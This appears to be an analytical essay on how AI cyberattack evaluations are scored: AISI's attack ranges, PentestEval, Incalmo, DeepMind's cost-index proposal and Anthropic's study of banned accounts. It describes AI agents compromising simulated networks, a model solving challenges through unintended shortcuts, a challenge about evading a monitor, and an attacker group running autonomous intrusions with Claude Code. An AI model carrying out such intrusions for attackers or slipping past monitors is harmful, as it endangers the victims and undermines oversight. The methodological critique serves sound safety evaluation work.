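"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in 4 subnets. Its 32 steps run from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, so the steps don't include breaking in from outside. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart that also marks nine larger milestones.

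In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

More models completed the attack over the following months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts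 and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The highest completion rate so far is 8 of 10, for Claude Opus 5. That figure is second-hand, from onyxdigital's personal blog post *It was in the system card*, which quotes AISI's findings as Anthropic published them.

If each model were scored by its best of ten attempts, every model that finished this range at least once would get 32 steps out of 32, so Kimi K3 would equal Opus 5. Ten attempts is also a small sample for comparing reliability. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 3 completions against 6 would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). Better evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint had improved is that it also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint could not finish.

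"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the office IT part of the network. AISI pointed out that this did not show the checkpoint was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it never reached them.

AISI allows each attempt on its ranges up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each could therefore all have failed where a single attempt of 100 million might have succeeded. Shorter attempts give a model more tries but less room to find and fix its mistakes. For the same reason, Meta's ten attempts of 15 minutes are not equivalent to one attempt of two and a half hours.

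Prices complicate the comparison further. A full attempt on the range cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.6 and an estimated 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that got less far. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Those runs would be a bargain if DeepSeek had a small chance of finishing each time, but a waste of money if it always stopped at the same place, and we can't tell which is true from its average number of steps.

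### Runs that average sixteen steps

An AI agent can average 16 out of 32 steps even if none of its runs stopped near step 16. Here are three invented sets of ten runs with that average.

| Set | Where the ten runs stopped | Lowest and highest | Runs that got beyond step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All at step 16 | 16 and 16 | 0 |
| B | Five at step 8, five at step 24 | 8 and 24 | 5 |
| C | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 8 and 24 | 4 |

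In set A, one obstacle, step 17, stops every run. A model that learned to pass it might go on to finish the attack, and a defender who understood it would know exactly what was holding the agent back. Set B has two obstacles, and set C has no single bottleneck. AISI's charts shade the area between the lowest and highest run, which distinguishes set A from the other two but not B from C. The clearest remedy is to publish the share of runs that reach each step, or at least each of the nine milestones.

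According to AISI's published figures, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven. The same calculation works for Kimi K3.

| Model | Average steps, all runs | Completed runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | About 15 |
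| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | About 18 |

When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6. Over ten runs, it completed 60 more steps in total than Opus 4.6, and about 48 of those came from three runs that completed the attack instead of stopping around step 16. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 averaged nearly the same number of steps, though only one of them completed an attack.

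These figures fit a network with a hard stretch near the middle, after which an agent has a good chance of finishing. They would also fit a model that makes better progress at every step on some runs than on others. The counts for each step would help to distinguish the two, because a hard stretch would stop many runs at about the same point.

AISI faced a similar question in July with GLM-5.2, another downloadable model. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that such curves of progress against tokens do not show why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to carry out a long plan. A lack of skill could persist until a more skilled model is released, but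 better software around the model might fix the planning problem.

Meta's method of filling in failed steps inflates scores for overall progress, but it could help find why GLM-5.2 stalled. Experimenters could prepare the network as it stands after step 11, start GLM-5.2 there with a fresh memory and a summary of what it has found, and see whether it passes step 12. If it does, the length of the task probably caused the stall.

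### Flags, hosts and stolen data

Evaluators who score an agent against a list of 32 steps assume they know which route it will take. Other teams count what the agent has gained, which doesn't depend on the route.

Hosts, the individual machines on a network, are the simplest such unit. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) counted a host as compromised when their agent had full administrative control of it. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which runs commercial cyber exercises. The agent took all 16 hosts in a military intelligence exercise and 11 of 13 in a company network. In both, it gained control of the whole domain, the system that manages accounts across the network, despite missing two hosts in the second.

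Host counts also have the opposite weakness, because they reward spreading even when it doesn't help the intruder reach the goal. An intruder who goes straight to one database and leaves may compromise only two machines, while a clumsier one compromises ten and never finds the data. Weighting hosts by importance would help, but evaluators would again have to decide what matters before the attack begins.

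Host counts are better for measuring defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI agents that watched the network and fought back. In the military exercise, the attacker's total fell from 16 hosts to none. In the company network, the best defender cut the total by 45 per cent and slowed the attack threefold. A smaller defending model detected the attacker sooner but made serious mistakes, including locking itself out, and the attacker still took 11 hosts. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown the better defender's partial success if the attacker still reached its goal.

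Where the exercises had flags, the team counted those instead. On eight simulated networks, their agent captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41 per cent. It solved all the small and medium-sized networks but did much worse on the large ones, so the average across networks can mislead in the same way as an average over runs.

Those eight networks come from a collection of 40 that Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built in *Incalmo*. Their main measure is whether the attacker obtained at least one critical asset, meaning a key machine or important data. This suits a breach like the one at Equifax, which inspired one of the networks, because the theft of a single database of personal records is a disaster. The measure is generous, though, because an attacker who stole one database out of ten from every network would succeed on every network while capturing only 10 per cent of the assets. Singer and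 colleagues therefore also report the proportion of assets captured and how reliably each attack succeeds.

The Incalmo results show how much a score depends on the software around the model. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, the best earlier system succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks, while the new system, Incalmo, succeeded on 37. In Incalmo, the model only chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and specialised programs carry them out. When the researchers analysed the earlier system's failures, they found that it had carried out only 1 to 30 per cent of the tasks in their reference solutions, depending on the model. It had also spent some of its effort on tasks unrelated to the goal. An agent's stage score measures the model and its tools together, so the same model may stall at lateral movement in one evaluation and pass it in another with different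 tools.

Evaluators can also divide a single stage into smaller steps. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit, from triggering the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. Its 41 flaws come from the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never produced a full exploit, while the best models produced full exploits for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still completed "The Last Ones" once. That network deliberately included a route through known kinds of weakness, so failing to produce a full exploit on ExploitBench did not rule out a complete attack on it.

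### A network with no planted route

AISI's later range, "Zero Energy", has no route for the evaluators to divide into steps. It simulates a research company with separate office, administration and research networks, and is better protected than "The Last Ones". The agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the agents this objective and no further guidance.

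Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Completion rates therefore distinguish the older model from the newer two, but not the newer two from each other. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with the median successful run taking 15.4 hours and costing $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429.

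A tally of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol gives little information about how close it came. Evaluators could still set checkpoints on such a range, like the first working account or the first machine the agent controls in each network, because any successful attacker is likely to pass some of them. These checkpoints would be fewer and further apart than the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", and an agent that found a new route might avoid even these.

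A configuration error gave the agents access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach only after compromising the outer machines. They had no login details, but they still skipped the opening part of the attack. Anyone counting steps from the outside inwards would have had to decide whether to credit them for that part. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between networks and to test agents starting from both outside and inside. The range's machines had automated protection, but nobody was responding to alerts.

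## PentestEval: stages tested separately and then joined

In AISI's "Zero Energy" range, a configuration error let the agents skip the opening of the attack. Researchers can also deliberately start a model partway through an attack and give it what a successful attacker would know by then. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a benchmark that divides a penetration test into six stages. At each stage the model receives the experts' output from the previous one, so a model that is bad at finding weaknesses still gets a correct list of them when it has to choose which one to attack.

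The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, each a vulnerable website modelled on reports of real incidents. Five professional penetration testers helped build the sites and wrote the reference answers. Some scenarios require exploiting one flaw, and others several in a particular order, but every attack ends when the attacker can run commands on the target. The six stages therefore cover roughly what an uplift study would call reconnaissance and exploitation, and none of them tests lateral movement or exfiltration.

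### Five scores in different units

Fixed scanning tools handle the information-collection stage without a language model, so every model starts from the same profile of the site. Yang and colleagues scored the other five stages. The table gives the average for nine models, the newest from August 2025, and the scores of GPT-4o, which the team later used for complete attacks.

| Stage | What the model receives | What the score measures | Average | GPT-4o |
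|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | The profile of the site | Overlap with the experts' list of weaknesses | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Weakness filtering | The experts' list | Overlap with the experts' shortlist of weaknesses that apply to this site | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Attack decisions | The experts' shortlist and the result of the last step | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Exploit generation | One weakness and the intended effect | Share of exploits that achieve the effect | 0.26 | 0.27 |
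| Exploit revision | A faulty exploit and its error message | Share of exploits repaired so that they run | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The overlap score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items across the two. If the experts list 10 weaknesses and a model lists 14, of which 7 match, the two lists contain 17 different weaknesses. The score is then 7/17, or 0.41, although the model found 70 per cent of the experts' 10. Claude 3.7, the best model at gathering weaknesses, had almost exactly these figures.

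For attack decisions, the model gives every weakness a priority from 0 to 4. PentestEval compares the model's order with the experts' using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. The correlation can be high even when the model makes a bad choice. In one scenario, Qwen-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a correlation of 0.976 but gave top priority to only one of the three weaknesses that the experts put first. In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues lowered this score to 0.325, which is the correlation multiplied by the one-third overlap. Both versions report the same average of 0.25 for the stage, so it is unclear which formula produced it.

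In exploit generation, 69 per cent of the models' programs and commands ran without syntax errors, but only 26 per cent did what they were meant to do. For exploit revision, PentestEval gave each model up to five attempts to fix 36 exploits with syntax errors. An exploit counts as repaired if it runs, whether or not the attack works. The average repair rate is 0.60 in one of the paper's tables and 0.62 in another.

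Yang and colleagues also averaged the stage scores into an overall figure of 0.41, which they called a mean success rate. The scores were two overlaps, a measure of agreement and two proportions, so their average isn't a success rate.

The separate scores are more useful for finding out why models fail. About half of the filtering errors came from misreading version numbers. For example, models decided that version 5.0.20 was outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but got it right when the range was written in plain words. In exploit generation, nearly half of the failed exploits left out required parameters. A test of the whole attack would have recorded both mistakes only as a failure. Testing the stages separately also avoids the floor effect at late stages, because all nine models attempt every stage however badly they did at the earlier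 ones.

### Complete attacks with GPT-4o

Yang and colleagues then tested five set-ups on whole attacks, all using GPT-4o and all starting with the profile of the site. PentestGPT advises a person, who carries out its suggestions and reports back. The team also ran a version in which an agent replaced the person. PentestAgent and VulnBot work without a human. The fifth was the team's own pipeline, in which GPT-4o goes through the benchmark's stages in order and uses the output of each stage in the next. Each set-up had 36 runs, three at each scenario, and a run succeeded if it reached the last step of the experts' attack.

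| Set-up | Success rate | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with human experts | 39% | 14 of 36 |
| PentestGPT, automated | 31% | 11 of 36 |
| The team's pipeline | 31% | 11 of 36 |
| VulnBot | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| PentestAgent | 3% | 1 of 36 |

The three extra successes with human operators are weak evidence that the humans helped. If the operators made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 60 per cent of the time. The 39 per cent also does not measure uplift, because the three experts who operated PentestGPT did not attempt the scenarios without it.

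VulnBot and PentestAgent may have scored low partly because of limits on how long they could work. Each system kept its original limits. VulnBot's three roles had only five interactions each, while PentestGPT's operators could continue as long as they liked. Gelei Deng, who helped design the benchmark, was also the first author of the paper that introduced PentestGPT, so the comparison is not entirely independent.

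### Why the stage scores cannot be multiplied

If every stage score were the probability of passing that stage, multiplying them would give the probability of a complete attack. GPT-4o's first four scores give

0.39 × 0.65 × 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.018

or about 2 per cent. The team's pipeline, which uses the same model and the same stages, succeeded in 31 per cent of its runs, about 17 times as often.

Overlap with the experts' list does not measure the probability of getting past a stage, because an attack needs only particular weaknesses. A model that finds 2 of 10 weaknesses scores at most 0.2, but it can still break in if those are the two the attack needs. Conversely, in one scenario GPT-4o Mini found 92 per cent of the weaknesses on the experts' list for the site, but it and the other eight models all missed the flaw the attack depends on, which was not publicly known.

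The score for attack decisions has a similar problem. It is a rank correlation, which can be negative, unlike a probability. A model that orders most of the list badly may also still put the right weakness first. The order matters less in this pipeline anyway, because it generates exploits for every weakness it selects, not just the top-ranked one.

Exploit generation is scored as the proportion of exploits that work, which is not the same as the proportion of attacks that succeed. Suppose that each of GPT-4o's exploits has a 27 per cent chance of working and that a site has three independent weaknesses, any of which would let the attacker in. The chance that at least one exploit works is 1 − 0.73³, or 61 per cent.

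Multiplying by GPT-4o's exploit revision score of 0.58 lowers the product from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent, which would absurdly mean that a chance to correct mistakes makes an attack less likely to succeed.

### Starting the pipeline from the experts' work

To find out how much each stage matters to the whole attack, Yang and colleagues reran the pipeline with expert output in place of GPT-4o's. They first replaced the list of weaknesses, then also the shortlist, and then also the attack decisions, so that each run in effect started at a later stage.

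| What the experts supplied | Stages left to GPT-4o | Published success rate | Range implied by the tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five | 31% | 28–31% |
| List of weaknesses | Filtering onwards | 50% | 56–69% |
| Shortlist as well | Decisions onwards | 53% | 58–75% |
| Attack decisions as well | Exploit generation and revision | 67% | 72–86% |

The last column shows that the published success rates conflict with the tallies of completed scenarios. Yang and colleagues report how many scenarios the pipeline completed in all three runs and how many in only one or two. With the experts' attack decisions, for example, it completed 7 scenarios every time and 5 some of the time. That makes at least 7 × 3 + 5 = 26 successful runs out of 36, or 72 per cent, but the published rate is 67 per cent. Either the rates or the tallies are wrong in all three rows with expert help, though both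 show a large improvement over the unaided pipeline.

The rest of this comparison uses the published rates. Better input clearly helped overall. Successes rose from 11 to 24, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time if the runs were independent. They are not fully independent, because three of them share each scenario. The evidence about single stages is much weaker. Adding the experts' shortlist gained one successful run, and adding their attack decisions gained five. Chance alone would produce a difference of five or more about a third of the time.

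Yang and colleagues conclude that attack decision-making is a major bottleneck, and write that the largest improvement appeared once they supplied the experts' decisions. The total gain was largest at that point, but it included the gains from supplying the experts' work on all the earlier stages. The largest single step came from the list of weaknesses, which added 19 percentage points, compared with 3 for the shortlist and 14 for the decisions. GPT-4o had scored higher on gathering weaknesses than on attack decisions, 0.39 against 0.27, so replacing the stage with the higher score helped more.

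The final row also gives a check on the exploit scores. When experts did everything else, GPT-4o only had to write and repair the exploits, and it succeeded in 67 per cent of runs. Its score for exploit generation in isolation was 0.27, so reading that score as the chance of completing the last part of an attack would have underestimated the model by more than half.

### Errors and information that no longer carry over

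Starting every stage from expert output removes two things that affect real attacks, the first of which is error carried over from earlier stages. In a normal run, a model that misses a weakness cannot exploit it later, so the record shows only a failed attack, even if the model could have exploited the weakness. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, call this "error cascading" and give it as their reason for separating the stages.

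But testing a stage on an expert's answer doesn't show how well a model copes with its own earlier errors. Across the 12 scenarios, the experts found 83 weaknesses that have no entry in the public vulnerability database. The models listed about 105 on average, of which only about 12 were on the experts' list. In the isolated filtering task, the model receives the 83 correct ones. In a real attack it would have to filter its own list, which is mostly noise, and a score of 0.55 on the experts' list doesn't show how well it would do that.

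Testing stages separately also removes information that an attacker picks up along the way. In one scenario, an early step exposes part of the website's source code, which mentions a hidden page that the attacker can use to get in. The team's pipeline added the page to its list of weaknesses as soon as it saw the code. PentestGPT noticed the page only after trying known flaws in the site's software and failing, and PentestAgent never noticed it. All three had seen the same evidence but differed in whether they used it to revise an earlier stage. A test that supplies a finished list of weaknesses does not require the model to revise that list.

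Language models had already shown trouble with this kind of continuity. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *PentestGPT* that models were good at particular sub-tasks, such as using testing tools and interpreting the output, but had difficulty keeping track of the whole test. Such a model would be expected to score well on isolated stages, but might still lose track during a long attack. The information missing from isolated tests can also help a model, because an attacker who has explored a site for an hour knows things that an expert's summary leaves out, and may write a better exploit as a result.

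A third difficulty is that PentestEval treats the experts' work as the only correct answer. A model that chose an unusual weakness would score badly on attack decisions even if it then broke in. Yang and colleagues report that no model found a valid attack outside the experts' annotations, so this probably had little effect on the nine models' scores. It would matter more for stronger models.

PentestEval also gave models the purpose of each step, such as logging in as an administrator before trying to run commands. The average score for attack decisions rose from 0.25 to 0.50, while asking the models to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31. This suggests that models struggled to see which weaknesses had to be exploited before others. However, the stated purpose gives away much of the ranking, so some of the gain comes from the experts' reasoning rather than the model's.

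An uplift study that starts all participants at a late stage and randomly assigns AI access there could use the same kind of expert handout, but participants would have to be able to understand it. A novice might not understand an expert's shortlist, and the AI arm could then do better simply because the chatbot explained it.

### The same design with newer models

GPT-4o and the other eight models are now well behind the best models, so the 31 per cent is not a good estimate of what AI can do today. Newer studies better show how the design works with other models and scores.

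Yu and colleagues tested five penetration-testing agents, using the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 70 vulnerable web applications in two stages. In reconnaissance, the agent has to name the weakness. If it fails, the researchers supply the correct name, so the exploitation stage always starts with the right target. Both scores are true proportions, unlike the overlaps in PentestEval, but they still leave the rate of complete attacks uncertain. One agent named 38 of the 70 weaknesses and exploited 43 once it had the names, so it could have done both on anywhere from 11 to 38 applications.

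The paper's main finding is that agents can exploit up to 90 per cent of weaknesses but find only about half on their own. These figures come from different conditions, because the agents that reached 90 per cent also had a library of tested attack templates. All five agents, running Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 50 of the applications both with and without the library.

| | Weakness named | Weakness exploited |
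|---|---|---|
| Without the library | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With the library | 84–90% | 62–90% |

Without the library, four of the five agents had reconnaissance and exploitation scores within 2 points of each other, and the fifth scored 12 points higher on exploitation. With the library, four agents scored lower on exploitation than on reconnaissance, and one scored the same on both. Which stage looks like the bottleneck therefore depends on the help the agent gets, and the headline comparison gave help on only one stage.

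Joining the stages remains hard for some newer systems. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 specialised attack systems and two general coding agents, mainly using DeepSeek v3.2. On tasks that required combining several weaknesses, 17 per cent of attempts completed the chain, and the rest either missed a weakness or failed to combine the ones they found. On tasks with a publicly known flaw, about 57 per cent of attempts named the right flaw but didn't produce a working exploit. These percentages match 5 and 17 out of 30 attempts, so they are rough. An isolated test of exploit generation would detect the failures on known flaws, but it might miss the failures to combine weaknesses.

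Yang and colleagues originally concluded that automated attackers need a workflow that enforces each stage, but their revised paper limits the claim to their own fixed pipeline. Peng and colleagues' results support the narrower claim, because the two general coding agents, which had only simple instructions and no prescribed stages, outperformed most of the specialised systems.

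## Weighting stages by what they cost attackers

PentestEval's overall figure weighted every stage equally, although a real attacker may need an afternoon to scan a company's website and two weeks to move through its network. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have access to records of real attacks, have suggested different ways to value the stages. Google DeepMind bases a stage's value on what it costs an attacker, and Anthropic bases it on the level of concern about attackers who use AI for that stage.

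### A price index for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind argue that the main danger from AI in hacking is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding an unknown flaw in software can take specialists months, which keeps most criminals from trying. To track such costs, the team proposed pricing a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods at different times.

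To select attacks for the basket, they drew on public databases of incidents and on records from Google's threat intelligence staff of more than 12,000 attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They count seven types in the abstract but describe only six: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, inserting malicious instructions into a website's database queries, and exploiting flaws that nobody else knows about (zero-day attacks).

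The last criterion biases the basket, so it would exaggerate the average effect of AI on crime. A price index made up of goods that economists expected to get cheaper would exaggerate the fall in prices in the same way. The basket is still a reasonable choice for a company deciding what to test.

Next, the team does a bottleneck analysis, looking for stages where attackers struggle to make progress. It considers the time, effort and specialised knowledge each stage requires, and how hard the work is to repeat on many targets. For zero-day attacks, the bottlenecks include finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit and keeping the flaw secret. For phishing, they include researching the target. The team makes these judgements in words, without estimating hours or prices.

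The team then designs a test for each bottleneck. The tests should measure how much faster someone finishes with AI, how often they succeed, how much expertise they still need and whether they can repeat the work elsewhere. The team combines the results into a "cost differential score", possibly weighted by how common or how critical each attack is.

### One invented basket

Suppose the basket holds two attacks, a data theft through a company's website and a phishing campaign that ends in a smaller theft. Specialists estimate the hours an expert needs for each stage, and tests measure the share of those hours that AI saves.

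| Stage | Time saved by AI | Website theft: hours without and with AI | Phishing campaign: hours without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 80% | 5 and 1 | 20 and 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 40 and 36 | 10 and 9 |
| Privilege escalation | 20% | 10 and 8 | 5 and 4 |
| Lateral movement | 10% | 40 and 36 | 10 and 9 |
| Exfiltration | 40% | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Whole attack | | 100 and 84 (16% saved) | 50 and 29 (42% saved) |

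A plain average of the five savings is 32 per cent, twice the actual saving on the website theft, because AI helps most with the stages that take the least time. In that attack, lateral movement takes eight times as long as reconnaissance, so a study that weighted stages by time would give it eight times as many points. In the phishing campaign, reconnaissance takes twice as long as lateral movement. Whether the two stages deserve equal points therefore depends on the attack, and researchers have to specify which one they mean.

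The overall score also depends on whether the two types of attack are weighted by frequency or by harm. Website thefts score 16 per cent and phishing campaigns 42 per cent. If phishing campaigns make up three-quarters of attacks, weighting by frequency gives 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 42, or about 36 per cent. If website thefts cause 90 per cent of the harm, weighting by harm gives 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 42, or about 19 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues would allow either weighting.

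Hours also leave out much of the burden on an attacker. An attacker who reuses one exploit against 100 companies spends only 0.4 hours per company on exploitation, which raises lateral movement from 40 to 66 per cent of the time spent on each website theft. Knowledge is even harder to convert into hours. A beginner may be unable to move through a network however long they try, so there is no baseline for calculating the hours saved. If AI lets that person succeed in 60 hours, a score based on time saved cannot count the result, although governments worry most about this case. Weights based on expert hours are therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps novices.

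### Google's results so far

Rodriguez and colleagues define the cost differential score but never calculate it. They publish solve rates and a grid, without numbers, that shades each phase of each attack by AI's potential to cut its cost. They also list examples of AI misuse across the kill chain but don't report how many of the 12,000 attempts fell into each phase, so readers cannot derive weights from those either.

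The solve rates come from 50 capture-the-flag challenges that the team built with outside organisations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 of them. It solved 40 per cent of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection), 30 per cent in malware development, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that other evaluations had not covered evasion enough.

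That may be right, but the solve rates are weak evidence for it. In one pair of challenges, the model had to search a large file system without setting off a monitor. It succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts with information about how the monitor worked and in 5 per cent without it. The score for a stage depends heavily on how hard the designers made its challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that evasion scored well partly because its tasks needed fewer exact commands in a row. They also did not have people attempt the same challenges, so they could not say how much time or money the model would have saved anyone.

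Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model solved 11 of the test's 12 challenges rated hard, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, which Google's experts decided to count. A challenge counts as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. This can hide even more failures than Meta's best-of-ten rule, although an attacker has to pay for every failed attempt.

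Google also prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Google decided that the model had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the "critical capability level", at which a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

The same report describes cost estimates that are much closer to the missing weights. Google's staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists to estimate the cost of every kill-chain phase, and they estimated what proportion of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. If c is a phase's share of the total cost and a is the proportion automated, the fraction saved on the whole attack would be the sum of c × a over the seven phases, assuming the automated work cost nothing.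 Google used the estimates to interpret its test results but did not publish them, so outside researchers can't use them. With only one or two specialists per attack, even Google would know little about how much experts disagree.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro but is still below the critical level, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. Google published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on that report and the accompanying model card, Google says in its summary that it cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. That statement covers all the risks Google assesses, not only hacking.

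### What attackers asked Claude to do

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic staff summarised what each account did, extracted the attackers' methods and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in that version.

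| What the attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Taking data from a local machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Exfiltration, impact, privilege escalation and lateral movement together account for only 8.7 per cent of observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly in the early stages, to prepare tools, and less once they are inside a network.

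The high figure for taking data from a local machine doesn't quite fit this, because stealing files happens late in an attack. Many of these people probably asked Claude to write a program that would collect files later. ATT&CK labels describe what a tool does on the victim's machine, so help with writing the tool weeks before any break-in can count as a late-stage tactic. An uplift experiment would count the same help at a different stage, because it credits a stage only when a participant passes it.

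Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) shows a similar pattern. It describes research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common uses of language models, much as they are for other users. Of the 13 ATT&CK techniques it lists as directly assisted by AI, 9 belong to Reconnaissance or Resource Development, and none to Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement or Exfiltration.

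From the first half of Anthropic's year of data to the second, uses that imply the attacker is already inside grew. Searching for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 per cent, while capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, they are modest, with 100 cases of account discovery becoming about 109. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle", and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

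### A score for how worrying an attacker is

Anthropic gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm and through which product, and up to 30 reflect the actual or potential consequences.

Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them. Someone who used Claude to build working malware but has not yet harmed anyone might score 25, 25 and 0. Multiplying would give that person zero, but adding gives 50, which is more useful to a company deciding whom to investigate. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

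They score techniques as well as accounts, and give the highest risk weights to lateral movement, extracting stored passwords and planting hidden pages that control a web server. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. If these averages were used as stage weights, lateral movement would be worth only 1.2 times as much as a typical technique. The factor in the invented website theft was eight, but the two numbers measure different things. An account can score many points for clear criminal intent whatever stage it has reached, which narrows the gap between the averages.

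The scoring method also creates part of the link between lateral movement and risk. Someone who has moved through a victim's network can do more damage, so they get more points for consequences. Guru and colleagues checked for this kind of circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts barely changed. They report no such check for consequences.

No set of stage weights would have captured what made GTG-1002 the most dangerous case. This group, which Anthropic named and exposed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100 after breaking into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It was more dangerous because it had built software around Claude Code that let the agent carry out reconnaissance, exploitation and lateral movement one after another, mostly without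 waiting for instructions. A person still directed the final removal of the data. Adding up points for each stage would give this group the same score as someone who had asked for advice on the same techniques one at a time.

### From 33 to 56 per cent

In Anthropic's study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is making it easier to run sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

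The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.28. If the mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become roughly 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce that rise. That is a lot for one year, so some of the rise is probably real. However, the selection of accounts may also have raised the ratio, because Anthropic kept only those with enough detail to map, and investigators may write more about serious cases, especially once they have learned what to look for.

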